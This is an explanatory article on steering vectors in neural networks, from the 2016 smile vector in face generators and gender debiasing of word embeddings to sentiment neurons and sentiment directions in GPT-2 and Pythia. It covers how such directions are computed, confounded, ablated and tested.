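# Steering vectors in neural networks, 2016 to 2026: finding a direction that stands for one thing and moving a model along it

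## What a steering vector is

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal state while it runs, to change its output in a chosen way. A vector for positive sentiment makes a language model more likely to continue a sentence cheerfully, without changing its weights or prompt. Researchers usually get such a vector by recording the network's internal state on inputs that have some property and on inputs that lack it, then subtracting the second from the first. The best-known early examples date from 2016, when researchers used such vectors to add smiles to faces drawn by image generators, though similar arithmetic on image generators is older. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "activation engineering" for the wider practice of changing a model's internal state at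 run time.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a series of simple calculations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts), usually applies a non-linear function to the result, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. You could plot an activation of two numbers as a point on a sheet of paper. Activations in language models are longer, typically 768 to 12,288 numbers according to Northeastern University's course page *Week 2*, but each is still a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction in that space is a way of moving, such as "two to the right for every one up", regardless of distance.

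Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a transformer produces text. The model splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. A series of layers then transforms these vectors. In each layer, a step called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second step works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

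What makes steering practical is that a transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it. If h₆ is the vector that enters layer 6, and f₆ is the calculation that layer 6 performs, then

h₇ = h₆ + f₆(h₆)

and so on up the stack. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as simply the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

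Suppose we add a vector s to h₆. Layer 7 then receives h₆ + s + f₆(h₆ + s), which still contains s in full, along with an output from layer 6 that has changed because its input changed. The same thing happens at each later layer, so a single addition affects the rest of the network both directly and through the changed outputs of those layers. Attention also carries the effects to later tokens.

Adding a vector to the stream doesn't guarantee a visible effect. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components delete information by reading part of the stream and adding its negative. It is also possible that no later layer responds to the added vector.

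### Making, adding and removing a direction

The commonest recipe is the mean-difference vector:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Here h is an activation, always from the same layer and usually from the last token of the input. Suppose a toy network's activations each have two numbers. If the average activation is (3,1) for inputs with the property and (1,1) for inputs without it, then v = (2,0). The property is associated with an increase of two in the first number and no change in the second.

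Averaging matters because any two inputs differ in many ways besides the property of interest. Over many inputs, these accidental differences tend to cancel, provided that both groups vary in the same ways. Researchers also reduce them by using contrast pairs, two inputs that differ as far as possible only in the property. Turner and colleagues used the prompts "Love" and "Hate". Any other difference between the groups becomes part of the vector. For example, if the inputs with the property are also longer, and length affects the second number, the averages might be (3,2) and (1,1). Then v = (2,1), and the subtraction doesn't show which part comes from the property and which from length. A second property like this is called a confound. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about real models, that a finite set of contrasting examples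 may yield a direction contaminated by other factors even when the concept has a direction of its own.

Steering adds the vector to an activation:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α sets how far to move the activation along the vector, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Starting from (0,2) with α = 1.5, the result is (0,2) + 1.5 × (2,0) = (3,2). The formula doesn't specify the layer or the tokens at which to add the vector. Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the coefficient by trial and error and added their vector at only some of the tokens. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) define steering as adding a vector at every token.

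Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction:

h' = h − (h·u)u

The vector u is v rescaled to length one, here (1,0). The dot product h·u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, which measures how far h extends along u. For (3,2) that is 3, so ablation gives (3,2) − (3,0) = (0,2). This is where the steering example began, because (0,2) had no component along v. The same steering would move (1,2) to (4,2), and ablation would then move it to (0,2) rather than back to (1,2). Ablation sets the component along v to zero whatever it was before, so it doesn't generally undo an addition.

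### Steering beside prompting and retraining

Two more familiar ways to change what a trained model does are giving it a different prompt and training it further, which is called fine-tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a landscape with a path running through it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way.

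Steering and fine-tuning are closely related. The basic step inside a layer is Wh + b, where h is the activation, W is a table of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed list of numbers. Adding αv to the result gives Wh + (b + αv), so a steering vector is equivalent to a change in the bias, as *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Fine-tuning can also change W, and because W multiplies the activation, that change pushes different inputs in different directions. In the notation of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning replaces W with W + δW, while steering replaces h with h + δh. An ordinary steering vector is the simplest case, in which δh is the same for every input. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vector has only 1,600 numbers. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, whereas fine-tuning is hard to reverse and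 can damage abilities the model had before.

Prompting is as reversible as steering and needs no access to the model's internals. It also works by changing activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token, and finds that the popular steering methods imitate this poorly. Steering with a learned coefficient for each token outperformed those methods, but prompting still worked better on more complex instructions.

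Mishra and colleagues proved that steering can produce internal states that prompting cannot. A model accepts only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so prompts can produce only isolated points in activation space, and a steered activation almost surely falls between them. The theorem is about exact internal states, so a prompt may well produce the same sentence as a steering vector. But when researchers bring about a behaviour by steering, that alone is not evidence that a user could bring it about with a prompt.

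### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting one fixed vector to work on many different inputs is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, when several concepts are present their directions add together, and the more intense a concept is, the further the activation extends along its direction.

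Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) calls these two properties "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling". Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, from a strong version, which covers all or nearly all.

### Reading a property and causing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses an activation to predict whether a property is present. It computes w·h + c, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h plus a constant c, and predicts that the property is present if the result is above zero. Researchers fit w and c to activations that they have labelled by hand or by rule. In the toy network, the probe could compute the first number minus 2, which gives 1 for (3,1) and −1 for (1,1).

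A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the direction defined by the probe's weights w. Suppose that in another network the two numbers always rise and fall together, so that inputs with the property sit at (3,3) and inputs without it at (1,1), but the later layers respond only to the second number. A probe on the first number will classify every input correctly. Steering an input without the property by adding (2,0) moves its activation from (1,1) to (3,1). This changes the probe's answer to "yes" but does not change the network's output.

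This happens often enough in real networks to matter. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several experiments on language models. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so it was useless for the task, and found that a probe could still learn to read it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing a property that a probe had read well did not always do much harm. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and this improved the model's grammar on sentences that tested subject–verb agreement. So probes do sometimes find what the model relies on, but a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has.

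In a recent example from robotics, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe at an early layer predicted how much of a task remained, accounting for 95% of the variation. When they changed the object in the instruction from a pear to an apple, the probe's output barely changed, so it was probably based on the images alone. They then moved the activation along the probe's direction by the equivalent of a fifth of the task. Probes at later layers showed no progress, and the robot's actions stayed far from those that belong to the later stage. They conclude that task progress is readable but not steerable. That conclusion is a little too broad, because the probe they used for steering was the one whose output barely changed with the instruction.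 Another probe, which they trained at layer 10 and whose output did change, might have worked better.

Two other papers also find the gap. In a study of medical errors, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) finds almost no correlation (−0.002) between how confident a probe was in each case and how much steering changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks the direction of a truth probe into smaller parts. Removing the parts closest to the probe's direction did little to change the model's answers. Removing parts chosen for both their closeness and how active they were flipped the answers nearly three times as often.

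*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which vectors switch a model to a given task with over 90% accuracy, but applying the model's own output step to them produces only incoherent words. Reading and steering are separate pieces of evidence, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that using both makes a stronger test than using either alone.

### Four tests of a clean direction

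Even a vector that both reads and steers may stand for something other than the property on its label. A clean direction is one that passes four tests:

1. It predicts the property. Activations on inputs with the property extend further along it than activations on inputs without.
2. It changes behaviour. Adding it brings out more of the property, subtracting it brings out less, and a larger coefficient has a larger effect.
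3. It works on inputs outside the data that produced it.
4. It leaves other properties alone.

These follow Braun's scale of progressively stronger conditions that a direction may satisfy. Braun adds that partial success is often enough for steering, and it is sensible to treat all four as matters of degree.

Prediction is the easiest of these tests to pass for the wrong reason. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept.

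The effect on behaviour is proportional to the coefficient only within limits. Xu and colleagues varied the coefficient on two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured how strongly each preferred the target concept. The preference grew roughly linearly for small coefficients, then levelled off. The models' answers were most coherent and relevant when the coefficient was near zero, and got worse as it grew in either direction. A fair test therefore has to check the quality of the text as well, because a steered restaurant review that only repeats the word "wonderful" would score very well on positivity.

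New sentences from the same template are a weak test of a steering vector, and sentences with a different topic, phrasing or language are a better one. The best inputs are those where the intended property differs from the property most likely to be mistaken for it. For example, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that directions named after correctness instead track how probable the model finds an answer. On questions the model gets right, the correct answer is also the most probable one, so these questions can't distinguish the two explanations, however many are used.

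Whether changing one property leaves another alone depends partly on the angle between their directions. Suppose another property has the direction (0.6, 0.8), also of length one. Ablation along (1, 0) reduces it to (0, 0.8), which is a fifth shorter. In general, if two directions of length one have the dot product ρ, ablation along either shrinks the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) sets out. Steering also affects other properties, since moving 3 units along (1, 0) moves the activation 1.8 units along (0.6, 0.8). These side effects are absent only when the two directions are at right angles.

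In real models the spillover can be large. *Decodable but Not Corrected* reports that 88% of its medical vector overlapped with the model's ordinary work on the task, and that erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Braun cites a language model that refused fewer harmful requests when researchers steered it towards positive sentiment. Some overlap, however, exists because the properties themselves are related. Toxic text is usually negative in tone, so a good direction for toxicity should also change sentiment somewhat.

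## The smile vector in image generators, 2016

In 2015 and 2016 several researchers found that they could make a computer-generated face smile by adding a fixed list of numbers to a compressed description of it. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, called this list a smile vector. White also ran an online service that added smiles to pictures or removed them. Removing a smile also made the face look more male, because of a confound in the photographs. The paper gives enough figures to work out the size of this confound.

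### Encoders, latent spaces and decoders

The networks behind the smile vector have an encoder, which reduces a picture to a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a picture. The latent space is the space of all possible codes. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes 12,288 numbers, while a code may have only a few hundred, so the encoder has to fit what distinguishes one face from another into far fewer numbers.

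One common design is the variational autoencoder, which is trained to make the decoder's picture match the encoder's input. Training also keeps the codes close to a bell-curve distribution around zero, so that a random code from this distribution should decode to a plausible picture. The other common design is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator turns random codes into pictures, a discriminator learns to distinguish these from real photographs, and the generator learns to make that harder. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it offers no direct way to find the code of an existing photograph. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) combined the two designs by using one network as both decoder and generator. The combined model produced sharper faces than an ordinary autoencoder and could still encode and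 edit real photographs.

Editing a latent code z uses the same formula as steering, z' = z + αv. If you treat the encoder and decoder as one long network, z is the activation at its narrowest point. But success with latent codes didn't guarantee that the same arithmetic would work in the middle of an ordinary network. A latent code should be easier to edit than an activation in the middle of a language model, because a face has only one code, while a language model has a separate activation for every token. The decoder is also trained to handle random codes, while the later layers of a language model normally receive only activations produced by text.

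Some regions of a latent space give poor results. White notes that nearly all random codes in a 100-dimensional space have a length close to 10. Halfway along a straight line between two of them, the length drops to about 7, and the pictures come out poorly. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) found in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* that moving a code too far along their gender direction produced a face that no longer looked like the same person.

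### From king and queen to smiling faces

The arithmetic came from research on word embeddings, which give each word a vector learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) recounts the famous example in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen".

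The example is less impressive than it looks, because the usual programs don't allow any of the three input words as the answer. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot lifted this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%. Most of the wrong answers were the word the program had started from, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Linzen had already pointed out in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) that if the right answer is the nearest neighbour of the starting word, the method can find it whatever the offset between the other two words. Image generators avoid this problem, because the decoder draws whatever code it receives and anyone can look at the result.

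In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) tried the same arithmetic on the codes of generated faces. Single faces gave unstable results, but averaging the codes of three faces for each concept made the results consistent.

Larsen and colleagues averaged over far more images, using CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs". They trained their network without the labels, then used them to compute, for each attribute, the mean-difference vector between the codes of faces with it and faces without it. Adding the "bangs" vector gave a face a fringe that matched its own hair colour and texture. They also warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy make-up and lipstick, and noted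 that their moustache vector was correlated with being male.

### How gender got into the smile vector

White used the same method for smiles and had the same problem. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) describes CelebA's "Male" label as a judgement from appearance, with little documentation of who made it or how they settled doubtful cases. So here "men" and "women" mean faces with and without that label. The first three columns below come from White's table, and the last is derived from them.

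| | Men | Women | Total | Men as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% | 35% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% | 48% |

In these photographs, 53% of the women and 40% of the men smile. White's text gives these figures as 58% and 42%, but those are the shares of women and men in the whole collection. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), which uses the same list of attributes, also finds that women make up 65% of the smiling faces.

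Now suppose that smiling adds a fixed vector s to a face's code, that being male adds another fixed vector m, and that b is the average code of an unsmiling woman. Then

mean(smiling) = b + s + 0.35m

mean(not smiling) = b + 0.48m

v = s − 0.13m

The naive smile vector combines a smile with about 13% of the change from a man's face to a woman's. Subtracting the vector to remove a smile therefore also adds about 13% of the change from a woman's face to a man's, and doubling the coefficient raises that to about a quarter. This fits White's observation that removing the smile brought male features into the pictures.

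Even an eighth of m matters, because m includes every average difference between the men and the women, and those differences are large in celebrity photographs. Hardly any of the men wear lipstick, and hardly any of the women have beards. More data would not have helped, since ten million photographs with the same imbalance would still give s − 0.13m.

### Balancing the data

White's repair was to copy some of the images until the data was balanced across both attributes. Because the vector is only a difference of averages, copying an image simply gives it more weight. When all four groups have equal weight, the vector becomes

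v = ½(smiling men − unsmiling men) + ½(smiling women − unsmiling women)

where each term is the average code of that group. Both brackets compare faces of the same gender, so gender cancels, and this holds even if smiling and gender don't add up as neatly as in the equations above. If men and women smile differently, the result is a compromise between their two smiles. White shows the balanced vector removing the smile from the same face without making it more male. That evidence is visual, though. Running a gender classifier on a few thousand edited faces would have been more convincing.

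Later papers adopted balancing. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balances smiling and gender before computing vectors for other attributes, and *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) balances several attributes at once. The number of combinations doubles with each added attribute, so age, gender and smiling make eight groups.

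Every group also needs enough faces. *SwordBench* (2026) counts 6,642 faces with moustaches in CelebA's training images, of which 99.96% have the "Male" label. About three don't, and these may be labelling mistakes. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found no moustache on 9.6% of the faces with a moustache label in its hand-checked sample. Copying each of the three faces two thousand times to balance the groups is unlikely to produce a good moustache vector.

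Shen and colleagues corrected the vector rather than the data. They found a direction for gender and used ablation to subtract it from the other attribute's vector. In their first generator, the directions for age and gender had a cosine of 0.49 (1 means the same direction, and 0 a right angle), and making a face older tended to make it male until they subtracted the gender direction. Smile and gender had a cosine of −0.10, a slight tilt away from male, and White's table would predict that negative sign.

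The correction failed in one of the latent spaces of another generator, StyleGAN. Moving along the age direction there also added eyeglasses, but the age and eyeglasses directions were already almost at right angles, so there was very little to subtract. Moving along one direction can therefore change another property even when the directions for the two properties are almost at right angles.

### Open mouths and blurred photographs

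White also counted open mouths and found that 36% of all faces smile with an open mouth, 12% smile with a closed one, 12% have an open mouth without smiling, and 40% do neither. Mouths are therefore open in 75% of smiling faces and 23% of unsmiling ones. By the same calculation as before, the naive smile vector contains about 0.52 of an "open mouth" vector, four times its share of gender.

People often open their mouths when they smile, so this correlation, unlike the gender imbalance, isn't a quirk of the collection. White balanced the data anyway and obtained separate vectors for smiling and for opening the mouth, which can give a face a closed-mouth smile or an open mouth without a smile. Whether the open mouth counts as a confound depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the most typical smile might reasonably prefer the unbalanced vector.

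Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry pictures, and CelebA has a label for blur, so White computed a blur vector and subtracted it from every code. The pictures became sharper but also brighter. White's explanation is that the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call a dark one blurry. Some dark photographs may also really have been blurrier, because dim light calls for longer exposures, and this would produce the same vector. White could not correct the problem by balancing the data, because CelebA has no label for brightness.

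To solve this, White ran a large set of training images through a blurring filter, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted one average from the other. Each copy differed from its original only in blur, so the two sets matched in brightness, gender and everything else. The new vector sharpened pictures without brightening them. The method needs no labels, but it works only for properties that a program can add to a picture, which in 2016 did not include a convincing smile.

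People can make such pairs themselves, however. In *Neural Puppet* (2016), a live demonstration at a machine-learning conference, visitors had two photographs taken, and the difference between the two codes became a new vector for editing other pictures. A single pair is quick to make, but if a visitor tilted their head between the photographs, the vector would include the tilt too. Turner and colleagues later used much the same method in language models, with pairs of prompts.

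### Reading smiles with the same vector

To compare vectors quantitatively, White used them as the weights of linear classifiers. The smile vector from a variational autoencoder correctly classified 87% of CelebA faces as smiling or not, while the one from a GAN with an encoder classified 68% correctly. Always giving the same answer would be right about half the time, and systems built for the task scored between 88% and 92%.

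Averaged over all 40 attributes, the two models scored 86% and 84%, close to the 87% of the best purpose-built system. These averages overstate how well the models detect attributes, because some attributes are rare. Both models scored 98% on baldness, but only about 2% of the faces are bald, so a program that always answered "no" would do just as well. The same is true of blur, where both scored 95% and about 5% of the pictures are blurry. Smiling is a fairer test because about half the faces are smiling.

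Even the 87% result is weak evidence that the smile vector captures only smiling. The test faces come from the same collection, in which men smile less, so a vector that also captures some gender wouldn't score lower and might score higher. The 68% result is also a poor guide to how well the vector steers, because White's pictures of a face gradually breaking into a smile come from the same type of GAN that did so badly at classifying. One possible reason is that the classifier depends on the encoder while the edited picture depends on the decoder, and the GAN's decoder may have handled expressions better than its encoder.

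A month after White's paper first appeared, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear classifiers as a general tool for studying networks and called them "probes". Alain and Bengio fitted a probe to the data for each layer, rather than obtaining its weights by subtraction as White had, and left the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw picture to 31% near the end of the network.

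Alain and Bengio explain that the layers turn the information about the picture into a form that can be read with a weighted sum, even though a later layer can't contain more information than an earlier one. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

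### Moving activations inside an image classifier

If training a classifier makes categories easy to separate with a weighted sum of its activations, those activations might also be useful for editing images. In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) tried this with VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. They took its activations at three layers, computed a mean-difference vector for an attribute such as smiling, and added a multiple of it to the activations of a new photograph. VGG-19 has no decoder to turn activations back into an image, so they adjusted an image's pixels step by step to make its activations match the new ones.

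They warned that if the faces with the attribute were older than those without it, the vector would also make the face look older. So for each photograph they averaged only the 100 most similar faces with the attribute and the 100 most similar without it, matching them on the other labels. Their test collection contained far more men than women, so they used only men.

Upchurch and colleagues compared their method with Larsen and colleagues' model on 38 faces and six attributes. They asked 136 online workers which picture showed the attribute better while still looking like the same person. The workers preferred the new method by 12 to 1 overall and by about 21 to 1 for smiles. Upchurch and colleagues observe that the older model often produced the right attribute but lost the person's identity, so the ratios reflect how well each method preserved identity as well as how good its vectors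 were.

This experiment comes closer to later steering than the other image work of 2016, because its vector moves ordinary mid-network activations. But the altered activations served only as a target for the search, and the rest of VGG-19 never ran on them, so the experiment couldn't test how a network behaves when someone changes its activations partway through.

### A gender direction in word embeddings

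While White was trying to keep gender out of a vector, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) were trying to remove it from a word embedding trained on Google News articles. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, they took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among these differences. They then removed the component along this direction from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse".

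By their measures, the change worked well. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and crowd workers judged 19% of them to be stereotypes before the change and 6% after it. The embedding now completed "He is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described "indirect bias", in which neutral words are close to one another because of gender. "Receptionist", for instance, was closer to "softball" than to "football". This example improved after they removed the direction, but they had no good way to measure the overall effect.

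*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that most of the gender bias in word embeddings was still there after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender in the original embedding and sorted their altered vectors into two clusters, using an algorithm that was given no information about gender. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. This kind of clustering divides the space with a flat boundary, so some other direction must still have separated the two groups. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the altered words also predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

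This is because removing one direction barely changes which words are close together. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg point out that a program screening job applications could still learn from such associations to favour men.

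## Sentiment, from one neuron to a direction

Alec Radford, one of the three researchers who did arithmetic on generated faces in 2015, soon turned to text. There, he and others studied sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. People can judge sentiment easily, as they can a smile, and the star ratings on reviews can serve as labels.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. It kept a list of 4,096 numbers as a running summary of the text and updated the whole list after every character. Each place in the list is called a unit or neuron. Training took a month and used no sentiment labels.

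Radford and colleagues then ran other reviews through the network and fitted a linear probe to the final list, with a penalty that keeps a weight at zero unless it helps. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the probe used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive of sentiment by itself. Checking whether this unit's final value was above a threshold classified full-length film reviews correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Such a unit probably forms because sentiment helps to predict text, since a review that opens with a complaint will probably contain more of them.

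They also had the network write reviews with the unit held at 1 or −1. At 1 it wrote praise for hammocks and trousers, and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper includes random samples but no count of how many had the intended sentiment.

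A unit is a special case of a direction, one that runs along a single axis of activation space. Let e be a list with a 1 at the unit's place and 0 everywhere else. The unit's value is then h·e, and holding it at a value c means

h' = h − (h·e)e + ce

which is ablation along e followed by adding a fixed amount. If a network stores a property along (0.6, 0.8) instead, no single unit carries it alone, but the weighted sum 0.6 × (first number) + 0.8 × (second number) does. Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may favour single units because parts of its update multiply the list entry by entry. A transformer's residual stream has no such reason to prefer the axes.

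### What remains without the neuron

Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest's *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* tested this by training classifiers with and without the unit.

| Units given to the classifier | Accuracy on single sentences | Accuracy on full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
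| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |

So the other units contain nearly all the same information, much as Gonen and Goldberg found for gender in word embeddings. On single sentences, most random sets of 100 units beat the sentiment unit, though a classifier with 100 weights has an advantage over one with a single weight. These experiments removed the unit from the classifier's input but not from the network, so they don't show how much the network's writing depended on the unit.

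Donnelly and Roegiest also added "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence. Accuracy fell from 92% to 52%, close to guessing, for the classifier that used all the units. The network's final state evidently reflected the last few words much more than the sentence as a whole.

### Pushing activations step by step

Overwriting a unit requires a network that has a suitable one. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) avoided this requirement by computing a new change to the activations for every token. They used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and a small sentiment classifier that takes the model's output vectors. Before each new token, they computed the gradient of the classifier's score, which gives the direction of change in the stored activations that would raise the score fastest. They moved the activations a small step in that direction,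 repeated this 3 to 10 times, and then generated the token. They also added a term that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, because the text otherwise became unrealistic.

They tried this on openings such as "The potato". In one example, the model was pushed toward negative sentiment and continued "The chicken" as "The chickenpox epidemic". Human judges found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of ordinary continuations and 39.6% of pushed ones. Generating several ordinary continuations and keeping the one with the best classifier score did about as well, at 41.5%. Combining the two methods reached 73.7%. Pushing alone lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, while the combination scored 3.29.

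The method is slow because each token needs several extra forward and backward passes through the network, whereas a steering vector needs one addition. The repeated gradients would be unnecessary if a two-class linear probe took as its input the same activation that was being changed. The probe's gradient would then always point along its weights w, so a fixed vector could do the same job. Dathathri and colleagues changed activations throughout the network and measured the result at the end, so the best change could differ from one text to the next.

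### Five ways to fit one direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a fixed direction in two transformer families, GPT-2 and Pythia. They filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with either all positive or all negative words. They used 55 adjectives to fit the direction and kept 30 for testing. They recorded the activation at the adjective, which the verb can't affect because it comes later.

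They fitted the direction in five ways. The first two used the mean-difference vector and the weights of a linear probe. The next two did not use the labels. One grouped the activations into two clusters with k-means and subtracted one centre from the other, and the other used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations vary most. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction to maximise the effect that swapping activations along it has on the model's output.

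In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the mean-difference and probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair, k-means and DAS, had 0.73. None of the methods' directions had a similarity above 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues treat all five as noisy estimates of the same direction, which is reasonable, though the k-means and DAS directions are 43 degrees apart.

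This agreement doesn't rule out a confound, because all five methods used the same adjectives. Spelling could be one, since six of the 24 negative adjectives used for fitting begin with "dis", "in" or "un", but only one of the 31 positive ones does ("incredible").

The tests on other words make spelling an unlikely explanation. The k-means clusters sorted verbs such as "loved" and "despised" perfectly at most layers. Tigges and colleagues also took words with activations at the far ends of each direction from ordinary web pages, and had GPT-4 label them as positive, negative or neutral. The directions agreed with these labels for 78% to 89% of the words. In 27 phrases with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", they tracked whether the value at the negated word switched from one side to the other by the tenth layer. It did in 89% of the phrases for the mean-difference vector and in all of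 them for the probe. At that depth, the direction reflects the meaning of the phrase rather than the word alone.

### Swapping and removing sentiment

To find out whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran a model on one text and replaced only the part of its activation along the direction with the part from another text. If h and g are the two activations and u is the direction with length one, then

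h' = h − (h·u)u + (g·u)u

With u = (1,0), h = (3,2) and g = (1,5), the result is (1,2). This is called directional patching. Unlike steering, it uses no coefficient, and the new value along u is one the model produces on real text.

They swapped values between positive and negative texts in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and counted how often its answer flipped. The real reviews were 460 pairs of phrases that the model had classified correctly, taken from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews.

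| Direction | Template sentences flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean-difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

These are the results at the best layer for each method. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to produce this effect, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or produce unnatural activations. Overfitting to the template can't fully explain its lead, because DAS also did far better than the other methods on real reviews. The mean-difference vector, the usual choice for steering, flipped only about one real review in six. With two or three dimensions instead of one, DAS flipped fewer real reviews (49% and 39%), which is some evidence that one dimension is enough.

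They tested ablation on a larger Pythia model, using real reviews that it had classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over guessing. Removing random directions changed its results by less than 1%.

This result is compatible with Donnelly and Roegiest's. They trained a new classifier after each deletion, and it could learn to use the remaining units, whereas the later layers of the Pythia model stayed fixed and couldn't adapt. A network can therefore represent sentiment in many places and still depend mostly on one direction when it answers.

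Tigges and colleagues also steered the smallest GPT-2 by adding the sentiment direction at the first layer, a technique they took from Turner and colleagues, who had subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The test used only one prompt, an enthusiastic film review. The model's continuations became gradually more negative as the coefficient fell, and were extremely negative at −17.

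### Sentiment at the commas

Some of the sentiment information the models used was at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous", and they measured the gap between its scores for the two words. They then swapped in information from a story with the preferences reversed. Swapping it at both the phrases that state the preferences and the commas after them reduced the gap by 75%. Swapping only the phrases reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%.

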